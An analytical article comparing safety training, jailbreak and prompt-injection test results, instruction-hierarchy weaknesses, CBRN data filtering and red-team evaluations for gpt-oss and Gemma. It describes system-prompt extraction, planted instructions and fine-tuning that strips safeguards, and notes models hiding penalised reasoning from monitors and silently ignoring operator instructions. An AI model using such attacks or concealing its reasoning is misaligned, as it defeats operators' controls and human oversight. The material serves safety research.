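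Those results had limits. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a critique by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, pointed out that the test jailbreaks were designed for models without this training, so attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* noted that o1 scored only about 95 percent on a benchmark of ordinary chat refusals.

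### What OpenAI reused, and what it hasn't disclosed

OpenAI lists deliberative alignment among its training methods in the gpt-oss model card. In the launch announcement, it says post-training was similar to that of o4-mini, the closed model it compares gpt-oss to throughout.

OpenAI doesn't identify the model that wrote the reasoning in the training examples. In the original method, the model being trained wrote it, as in step 3. For gpt-oss, the reasoning could have come from an early version of gpt-oss or from o3 or o4-mini. In the abstract of the card's research-paper version, OpenAI mentions "large-scale distillation", which suggests that another model supplied some of the training data. OpenAI doesn't name that model there or say whether the distillation included safety examples.

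If gpt-oss generated the reasoning it was trained on, it inherited a procedure and a set of policies. If o3 generated that reasoning, gpt-oss was also trained to imitate o3's judgement about borderline cases. Such imitation can backfire, as it did when Zhang and colleagues trained small models on o1-mini's answers.

OpenAI was also moving to a newer method when it released gpt-oss. Six days after the release, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) described the safety training of GPT-5, the next closed flagship. The paper reported that o3 depended too heavily on how a request was worded. The model gave a full technical answer to a question about igniting pyrotechnic material, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. Models trained either to comply or to refuse are prone to this error on dual-use topics, where the same facts can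 serve a fireworks technician or an attacker.

The newer method keeps the structure of deliberative alignment but changes the reward. One score, s, measures how safe the answer is, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

r = h × s

In an example with invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0.9 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and an answer limited to general safety advice gets 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the policy allows. Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with the new reward was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

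For gpt-oss, OpenAI mentions only the older method. If it used nothing newer, gpt-oss probably shares o3's weakness on dual-use requests.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

OpenAI said that gpt-oss offers "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". OpenAI's own test results largely support this claim for refusals. The scores below are the share of responses that an automated grader judged not unsafe, so a perfect score is 1.

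OpenAI says both open models generally score within one or two points of o4-mini on its standard set of requests for forbidden content. The largest shortfall was on one category of personal data, where gpt-oss-20b scored 0.947 and o4-mini 0.975. All the models scored so close to 1 that OpenAI no longer considers the test useful for measuring progress. It built a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, from multi-turn conversations that are more like those it sees in practice.

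| Production Benchmarks category | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent hate | 0.895 | 0.901 | 0.832 |
| Personal data | 0.888 | 0.921 | 0.847 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.832 | 0.819 | 0.695 |
| Illicit sexual content | 0.919 | 0.852 | 0.857 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.967 | 0.866 | 0.862 |
| Extremism | 0.932 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Threatening hate | 0.898 | 0.829 | 0.795 |
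| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.692 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.817 | 0.744 | 0.845 |
| Self-harm intent | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.862 |
| Self-harm instructions | 0.910 | 0.899 | 0.901 |

gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of the eleven categories, tied in one, and did worse only on violent wrongdoing. gpt-oss-20b beat o4-mini in seven and lost in four, three of them by half a percentage point or less. Its largest loss was also on violent wrongdoing, where it gave an unsafe response 25.6 percent of the time, compared with 15.5 percent for o4-mini. An average over all the categories would hide this weakness, which matters because help with violence is among the more serious things a model can provide.

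All three models also did poorly on non-violent wrongdoing, failing about a third of the time. They did better on both kinds of wrongdoing than GPT-4o, which answers without a chain of thought and scored 0.573 and 0.633. That fits the idea that reasoning about policies helps, though GPT-4o differs from them in many other ways.

OpenAI also inserted known jailbreaks into harmful requests. Across four kinds of harm, gpt-oss-120b scored between 0.979 and 0.993, gpt-oss-20b between 0.960 and 0.982, and o4-mini between 0.974 and 0.991. These scores are close, but the failure rates can still differ by a large factor. On non-violent crime, gpt-oss-20b failed 4 percent of the time and o4-mini 2 percent, so an attacker who kept trying would succeed about twice as often with gpt-oss-20b.

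OpenAI lets users set gpt-oss to low, medium or high reasoning effort. It reports capability scores at all three levels but only one score per model on each safety test. Since deliberative alignment works through the chain of thought, a model run at low effort to save money might refuse harmful requests less reliably than it did in OpenAI's published tests.

Outside researchers have also found gpt-oss hard to jailbreak by the standards of open models. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reported that attacks using altered text succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 18.5 percent of the time on average, the lowest rate of any model tested. The highest was 85.5 percent, for a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral. Size didn't explain the results, since some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025),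 which tested attacks spread over several turns, found both gpt-oss models among the more resistant and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 among the least resistant.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency NIST, also tested gpt-oss, comparing it, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of harmful requests when testers used publicly known jailbreaks, and DeepSeek's with 95 to 100 percent. The American range covers closed models as well as gpt-oss, so it shows only that gpt-oss was much closer to its closed siblings than to DeepSeek's open models.

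All these tests measure the model as OpenAI released it, and CAISI has since cautioned that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

### Why businesses can rely less on system messages

A business that builds a product on a language model usually controls the model through instructions that customers don't see. The instruction hierarchy is meant to stop customers from overriding those instructions. Gpt-oss ranks the system message first, then the developer message, the user's messages, the model's own earlier text, and the output of tools such as web search. When a company rents access to gpt-oss from a hosting provider, the company typically writes the developer message and the provider controls the system message.

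To teach this ranking, OpenAI collected examples in which messages conflicted and trained gpt-oss to follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI then tested whether users could extract the system message, make the model say "access granted" without meeting a secret condition, or trick it into revealing a forbidden phrase or a password.

| Test (higher is better) | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
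| Keeping the system message secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Withholding "access granted" | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Phrase forbidden by system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Password in system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Phrase forbidden by developer message | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Password in developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The open models do worse than o4-mini on almost every test. Users extracted the system message from gpt-oss-120b in 16.8 percent of attempts, compared with 0.7 percent for o4-mini. gpt-oss-20b did worst on the "access granted" test, failing 36.1 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for o4-mini.

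Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on gpt-oss-20b. Its instructions contain a staff discount code and tell the model to approve a refund only if the customer gives a valid booking number. The refund rule resembles the "access granted" test, in which users got around gpt-oss-20b's instructions more than a third of the time. The company would have this problem less often with o4-mini. If it uses gpt-oss, it shouldn't rely on the model alone to approve refunds. Ordinary software can check the booking number before the company issues a refund, and the discount code should be kept out of the prompt.

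OpenAI similarly concludes that a developer who discovers a new jailbreak in gpt-oss may be less able to block it by adding a warning to the system message than OpenAI would be with o4-mini. The developer can instead fine-tune gpt-oss to resist the attack, but that requires training data and more skill than editing a system message.

OpenAI says more research is needed to explain the weaker results. Size may be part of the reason, since gpt-oss-20b did worse than gpt-oss-120b on five of the six tests. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar pattern in Gemma 4, whose larger versions gave more weight to the system message. But the study also found that model families differed greatly, and in some the system message had no special influence.

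*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compares gpt-oss with twelve Qwen models. Its 1,080 scenarios contain instructions that no single reply could satisfy, such as two different styles for naming the fields in a file. When the operator's policy came first, in the developer message, gpt-oss followed it in most of the conflicts where it followed either instruction. Every Qwen model followed the equivalent system message less than half the time. OpenAI's training seems to have had some effect, though gpt-oss falls short of o4-mini.

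The effect was unreliable, though. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, all the models, including gpt-oss, followed the policy less often when it was in the system or developer message than when the same text was in a labelled user message. Even when the priorities were stated outright and there were only two levels to rank, no model reached 95 percent. The models mentioned a conflict in at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one instruction over another, so a business would get little warning that the model had ignored its instructions.

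OpenAI's published hierarchy tests cover attacks by users but not instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Results from one kind of attack may not carry over to the other. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of various models. The configurations upheld system instructions against users 84.6 percent of the time on average, but upheld users' instructions against text from tools only 69.6 percent of the time.

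*Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment* (2026) tested gpt-oss with instructions hidden in the kind of notices that warn pilots about hazards. The attack succeeded 56.7 percent of the time against gpt-oss-120b and 57.1 percent against gpt-oss-20b, compared with 52.9 to 63.9 percent against five other open models. The test had no matched control, so the exact rates are uncertain, but gpt-oss showed no clear advantage. It performs much better against jailbreaks, where the user openly asks for something harmful. A planted instruction can look like an ordinary part of the task, and a policy about harmful content gives the model little reason to reject it.

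The hierarchy also works only if the software running gpt-oss marks each message with its role, using the chat format OpenAI trained the model on. Even then, it protects the business from its customers but doesn't protect the public from whoever runs the model, because a person with the weights on their own computer writes the system message.

### Reasoning that OpenAI left unrestricted

Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its whole chain of thought. OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on that text, even to make it follow the company's content rules, because its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and still misbehave. OpenAI wanted an accurate record of the model's reasoning because it helps people catch misbehaviour.

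The chain of thought can therefore contain false statements, language that OpenAI wouldn't allow in an answer, and information the model has been told to withhold. In an example from the launch announcement, OpenAI told gpt-oss-120b never to say "5" in any form. When a user asked it to count to five, its answer ended with "about 4.9", but it used the number freely while reasoning about how to avoid it. OpenAI says the model often disobeys instructions in its reasoning while following them in its answers. If the travel company displayed the raw reasoning, customers might be able to read the discount code there without tricking the model. OpenAI advises developers to filter or summarise the reasoning before showing it to users.

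OpenAI's two accounts of supervising the chain of thought are hard to reconcile. In the launch announcement, it said that neither gpt-oss model had direct supervision of its chain of thought. But deliberative alignment fine-tunes a model on examples of reasoning, and in 2024 OpenAI described the chain of thought as supervised during that stage. The company may be using "direct supervision" to mean rewards and penalties during reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on examples of good safety reasoning, then rewarded good answers without scoring the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues describe judges that score only the final answer in the successor method. Alternatively, OpenAI may have changed deliberative alignment for gpt-oss.

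A model trained on examples that discuss policies may keep discussing them in its reasoning even when it goes on to do something harmful. People who monitor that reasoning for signs of trouble could then miss the failure if they rely on whether it sounds careful.

### How much depends on the model being trained

Deliberative alignment can teach a model to consult a rule, but it doesn't supply general knowledge. OpenAI tested the models' accuracy on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about people. None of the models could search the web. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered incorrectly.

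| Measure | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, correct | 0.168 | 0.067 | 0.234 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | 0.782 | 0.914 | 0.750 |
| PersonQA, correct | 0.298 | 0.155 | 0.356 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | 0.491 | 0.532 | 0.361 |

OpenAI expected the open models to do worse because smaller models have less factual knowledge. The SimpleQA figures fit that explanation. If the questions a model got neither right nor wrong are those it declined to answer, gpt-oss-20b and o4-mini each declined about 2 percent, but o4-mini was right more often. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b also declined less often than o4-mini, at about 21 percent of questions versus about 28 percent. A developer can give gpt-oss a search tool for tasks in which errors are dangerous, but reusing o4-mini's safety training won't give it o4-mini's knowledge.

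A model's earlier training may also limit how well deliberative alignment improves its refusals. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, applied a version of the method to six small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, including a Gemma 3 model. Seven reasoning models of different sizes wrote the training examples as teachers, and a safety classifier acted as the judge. Some of the small models then went through reinforcement learning.

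The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. Some students learned more from a weaker teacher, even after reinforcement learning. But when the smallest teacher, with 1.5 billion parameters, taught the largest student, the student's scores on general tests fell by about half.

The method still made students harder to jailbreak. Against an automated attacker that revised its prompts after each failure, the attack success rate fell from 68 to 18 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, but only from 88 to 68 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Llama student. The amount of protection differed greatly between the two students, though two are too few to establish a trend.

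To examine the remaining failures, Pathmanathan and Huang had each student answer every harmful prompt eight times. For many prompts that a student had failed on the first try, more than half of its answers were safe, so it had evidently learned to handle these prompts, but not consistently. Even the unsafe answers often came with reasoning in the teacher's style.

To find where the unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with the same model before deliberative alignment, which they call the base model. At each token of an answer, they measured how far the two models' predictions differed, then took the average:

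D = (1/L) × Σ KL(P_after ‖ P_before)

L is the number of tokens, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Unsafe answers had lower averages than safe ones, meaning the two models' probabilities were closer on the unsafe answers. The researchers conclude that these answers are left over from the base model, whose behavior the new training had masked but not removed.

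They also used the idea to choose among eight answers to a prompt, picking the one for which the student's internal activity least resembled the base model's. This cut the attack success rate by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three tests, while picking at random made little difference. Their method also lowered test scores by 7.6 percent in maths and 11.4 percent in general knowledge.

The selection method works, but the explanation for why it works is less certain. The base model wouldn't normally write a refusal that discusses safety policies, so safe answers would differ more from its usual output regardless of where the unsafe answers came from. The evidence is stronger that the student's starting point matters, because students with the same teacher and training data ended up with different levels of safety.

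These results are only indirect evidence about gpt-oss. None of the teachers or students came from OpenAI, and even the largest student was smaller than gpt-oss-20b. The students were ordinary chat models learning to reason from another model's examples, and the researchers trained only a small set of additional weights. OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning and may have had gpt-oss write its own examples. Outsiders would need a copy of gpt-oss from before its safety training to repeat the comparison, and OpenAI didn't release one.

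Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *EOPSA* that training a model on safe answers written elsewhere often weakens its general reasoning, because the examples don't match how it normally writes. They build on a form of on-policy distillation in which a copy of the model that sees safety guidelines corrects a copy that doesn't. Deliberative alignment also gives the model guidance and then removes it.

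The further the student has gone into an unsafe reply, the less often the teacher, the copy with the guidelines, can steer it back. Liu and colleagues therefore stop training on a reply once the teacher's corrections become unreliable. They also ignore differences in style and train on only about 2 percent of the tokens, mostly those where a reply turns towards caution or refusal. In tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, this improved safety and preserved reasoning better than training on every token. A developer could use the approach to adapt its safety training to each open model without any reasoning from the flagship.

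## Training-data filters built for one model and applied to another

Deliberative alignment affects how gpt-oss uses the information it learned in training. OpenAI also tried to limit that information by removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from the model's pre-training text. Because a filter like this works on documents, a company can build it for one model and then run it on the training data of another.

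### How a filter decides what to remove

A classifier, usually a small model, scores each document by how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer picks a cut-off and drops every document that scores above it. Filtering is hard because hazardous documents are rare and look a lot like useful ones.

Suppose a developer has 50,000 documents on biology and chemistry, of which 1,000 are hazardous. The counts below are invented. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous.

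| Cut-off | Hazardous removed | Hazardous kept | Harmless removed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 200 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 2,100 | 90% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 990 | 10 | 18,810 | 99% | 5% |

Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2 removes 90 more hazardous documents, but also 16,710 more harmless ones. A company might choose 0.5 for a closed model, since it can also screen the model's answers and ban users. For an open model it might prefer 0.2 and accept that the model will be worse at biology. If it reuses the closed model's filter without changing the cut-off, it keeps a trade-off chosen for a model with those other safeguards.

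A filter's accuracy can also change with the documents. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several ways of detecting CBRN material, using test documents written by a language model. They scored most of them by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, scored highest, at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when the researchers filtered real pre-training data with the small model followed by Sonnet, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

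The small classifier worked better alone. The researchers trained one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then gave both multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would get 25 percent. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only the accuracy above guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

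The filtered model showed no significant loss on harmless subjects. But even the unfiltered model knew little about the hazardous ones, so the filter could not have reduced that knowledge by much. Chen and colleagues also left open how much of the lost knowledge an attacker could restore by fine-tuning.

### The GPT-4o filters in gpt-oss

The filters used on gpt-oss's pre-training data are the clearest documented case of an open model reusing part of its closed sibling's safety work. OpenAI covers them in one sentence of the model card, where it says it filtered the data by "reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o".

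OpenAI has published little about the original filters either. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) says OpenAI used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a service that sorts content by type of harm, to remove several kinds of material, including CBRN content. OpenAI doesn't report the CBRN filters' precision, recall or cut-off, or how much text they removed. It does report a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English for a different classifier, which checks that GPT-4o speaks only in approved voices. Its account of gpt-oss's pre-training also omits the missing details about the CBRN filters.

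Other companies are no more forthcoming. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked at what several leading developers had said about filtering and found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, called the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright.

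The missing figures matter because OpenAI applied the filters to different data. GPT-4o's pre-training data ended in October 2023, while gpt-oss has a knowledge cut-off of June 2024, so the filters had to handle newer documents. The gpt-oss data also focused on science, technology, engineering, maths and coding, which probably means more borderline documents and therefore more mistakes of both kinds. OpenAI doesn't say whether it rechecked the filters on the new data.

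The filters also matter more in gpt-oss than in GPT-4o. In the GPT-4o card, OpenAI wrote that most of its effective safety work comes after pre-training, because filtering alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". That is reasonable for a closed model, since users can't remove the later protections. Anyone with the weights of gpt-oss can train away its refusals and run it without a monitor, but to restore the missing knowledge they would have to find it somewhere and train the model on it.

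### How much retraining a filtered model withstands

Refusal training leaves hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, and O'Brien and colleagues note that attackers can undo existing post-training safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates to the weights), often fewer. They wanted to know whether a model that had never learned a hazardous subject would resist such attacks for longer.

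The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents about biology related to weapons. The list came to about 6,000 terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post on the project. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, or 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pre-training.

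In the final stage of pre-training, a milder version of the filter ran a classifier on the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless. This cut the share removed at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the computing used to train a model.

Both filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. To test for hazardous knowledge, the researchers asked about related biology that is not itself dangerous. When they scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

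The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could. They also held up when fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of a hazardous subject.

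Several groups have since tested filtering on other models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a stand-in for weapons material and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed whole documents, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute, and when they removed individual medical tokens instead, only as well as one trained with less than one seven-thousandth. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using data that included virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. If the trend continues, filtering should affect gpt-oss-120b more than any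 of these models, provided the filter catches enough of the targeted material.

The evidence on fine-tuning is less encouraging. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing unlearning, well below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, while undoing token removal took 13 times as many as undoing unlearning.

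Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found document filtering less effective. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content, then fine-tuned the models on articles from PubMed, a medical research database. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, caught up with an unfiltered one after 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on about 3,000 times as much text.

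The two experiments measured different things, which may explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, which can improve as the model picks up the vocabulary and style of medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts. An attacker needs those facts, so the second measure is more relevant to the danger. However, O'Brien and colleagues' models were also larger and trained on far more data.

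Glarou and Jaggi also made filtering more effective. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. With this addition, the largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone. A developer that already has a filter can use the documents it removed for these extra steps.

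### The price of putting the knowledge back

The main challenge to *Deep Ignorance* concerns the cost of reversing its safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance* takes close to 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or about $50. It concludes that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. *Deep Ignorance* describes its models as resisting the same amount of training, but acknowledges that this amount is small in absolute terms and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands.

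O'Brien and colleagues expect that getting the data would be the main obstacle for attackers. The documents they used in their own attacks came from a project whose datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make and covered only harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. Collecting truly hazardous documents might take more expertise, and someone with that expertise needs the model less.

In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and left out proteins from viruses. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. Fine-tuning them on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters, this fine-tuning cost between $47 and $79. The missing sequences came from a public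 database that labels proteins by organism, so an attacker could collect them with little expertise.

Filtering protects best against knowledge that is scattered across many documents and takes an expert to recognise, and it adds little where someone has already gathered the material in one place. OpenAI's filters cover several kinds of weapons, and the protection probably differs between them.

A filter can also interfere with refusal training. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model whose training data had whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The model whose data had only individual tokens removed learned the distinction, and refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model. A company that reuses both a filter and a refusal method therefore has to test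 them together, even if each worked well in the flagship model.

### Information the model can look up

A filter limits what a model learns in training but doesn't stop it from using a document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstract.

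This is a serious gap for gpt-oss, because OpenAI trained it to search the web and open pages. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find a document with a search tool can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. That argument is good for a single fact in an abstract but weaker for a technical paper the reader can't follow, since a capable model can explain the paper and combine it with others. OpenAI gave gpt-oss web browsing in its malicious fine-tuning test for biology, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than o3. But without an unfiltered gpt-oss for comparison, outsiders can't tell how much the filters contributed.

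Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from pre-training data, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and that those facts come from a small number of documents. A model can be abusive, or try to comply with a harmful request, without them.

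### Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Pro

Google's public descriptions of Gemma's filters mostly concern offensive or illegal content. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions filtering for unsafe output but doesn't describe a filter for weapons knowledge. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists "safety filtering" for Gemma 4 and says this may include removing pornographic, violent or illegal sexual content, but it doesn't mention CBRN material. Google may well filter for it anyway, but readers can't check.

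The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, assessed this summary in August 2026. AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports that the summary "differs only minimally" from Google's summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. AIAL gave the Gemma summary a C for both transparency (59.54 percent) and usefulness (53.6 percent). The section on public datasets scored only 6.92 percent for transparency because Google described the data in general terms where the form requires a list.

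The similarity is consistent with Google training both families on much the same data with the same filters. But the answers are so general that Google could also have reused the wording for two different datasets. For example, the form gives three broad bands for the amount of text, and the highest covers anything over 10 trillion tokens.

Google states in the summary that it used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic training data, so Gemma 4 learned from text that Gemini wrote. The technical report leaves this unclear. Google doesn't say whether that text included refusals or whether it put the text through a safety filter.

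Even proof that Gemma and Gemini share a filter wouldn't show that the filter is good. In the invented example, the strictest cut-off misses 1 percent of hazardous documents and the loosest misses 40 percent, and a developer could truthfully call either one "safety filtering". Outsiders would need the filter's recall on expert-labelled documents, or a comparison between models trained with and without it, to tell which they were getting. Google has the means to run that comparison, as Anthropic did, and could publish the result without revealing the filter's criteria.

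## Shared red teams, and judging an open model by tests of a stronger closed one

Outsiders can't inspect a company's data filters, but the company can test the finished model before releasing it. If it already tests a flagship, it can save effort by running the same tests on the open sibling. It can save more effort by skipping some tests because a stronger model has passed them, but then it is inferring the open model's results instead of measuring them. Google has done both with Gemma.

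### Testing Gemma with Gemini's tools

Google bases its tests of both families on the same safety policies. For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind's policies covered abusive, dangerous and sexual content, harmful disclosures of personal information, and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. Google gives a model many artificially generated prompts meant to provoke violations, and human raters label whether each answer violates a policy. The share of answers that do is in effect an attack success rate under Google's own rules.

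Most of the work for such a test goes into writing the policies, building the set of prompts and teaching the raters to apply the rules consistently. Google has to do all of this for Gemini anyway, so testing Gemma adds only the computing and the raters' time. Because Google runs Gemini as a service, it can also turn tricks that people try on Gemini into new test prompts for Gemma.

Google has no comparable view of how people use Gemma. When it released Gemma 3, it wrote that it had not yet received any reports of malicious use of Gemma models. This is weak evidence of safety, since a person who misuses Gemma on their own computer has little reason to report it.

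A reused test can also miss weaknesses specific to the open model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models refused harmful requests about as reliably as o4-mini, but users extracted system messages from them far more often. A company that reused only its tests of harmful requests would have missed that difference.

How much a clean result shows also depends on the number of prompts. If raters find no violations in n independent answers, a standard rule of thumb puts the true violation rate below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A clean result on 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 percent. Google describes its number of queries only as "large" and gives Gemma's violation rates in words, not figures.

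### Three generations of published results

Google has published fewer results on Gemma's dangerous capabilities with each generation.

| Subject | Gemma 2 (2024) | Gemma 3 (2025) | Gemma 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy violations | Described without a rate | Described without a rate | Described without a rate |
| Knowledge relevant to weapons | "Low" | "Low" | No result |
| Hacking | Scores | No result | No result |
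| Self-proliferation | Scores | No result | No result |
| Persuasion | Scores | No result | No result |

Google tested Gemma 2 for abilities including hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion, and published its scores beside those of two Gemini models. The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated server and retrieve a secret. Self-proliferation means that a model copies itself to other machines and acquires the resources to keep running. To test persuasion, Google had people talk to the models and measured, among other things, how many wanted to talk to them again.

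| Test | Gemma 2 27B | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (InterCode-CTF) | 34 of 76 | 28 of 76 | 62 of 76 |
| Google's own hacking challenges | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 4 of 13 |
| Challenges based on Hack the Box | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Detecting vulnerable code (SecretPatch) | 72% | 74% | 67% |
| Self-proliferation tasks completed | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
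| Self-proliferation milestones | 22 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| People who would speak to the model again | 75% | 65% | 70% |

These results let readers judge how close Gemma 2 was to doing something dangerous. For example, it reached about half of the self-proliferation milestones but failed even the easiest complete task, installing a Bitcoin wallet.

For Gemma 3, Google DeepMind ran what it called "a streamlined set of evaluations" and reserved in-depth testing for models that might pose a heightened risk. It made one exception, giving Gemma 3 multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological, nuclear and chemical hazards because the model was better at science and maths than its predecessor. Google concluded that the model's knowledge of these hazards was low.

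Multiple-choice questions measure whether a model can recognise a fact. Somebody trying to make a weapon would also need help with planning and working out why a step failed. A model that doesn't know the basic facts is unlikely to be good at either, so a low score is reassuring about the model as released, but less so about a copy that can search the web or has been fine-tuned on specialist texts.

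Google says it gave Gemma 4 "the same" safety evaluations as Gemini, but the technical report contains no safety scores. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, repeats the claim and describes large improvements over Gemma 3 in every category of content safety, but it gives no rates and has no results for weapons knowledge or hacking. Its list of forbidden content also omits personal information and bad medical advice, which were on the Gemma 3 list, so readers can't tell whether the improvements extend to them.

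Google publishes more about its flagship models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate report on severe risks in CBRN weapons, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation. If Gemma 4 went through every evaluation that Gemini does, Google should have results for it in the same four areas, though it may have decided not to publish them. Google says it tested Gemma 4 in keeping with its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, so the lack of published results doesn't show that Google skipped the tests.

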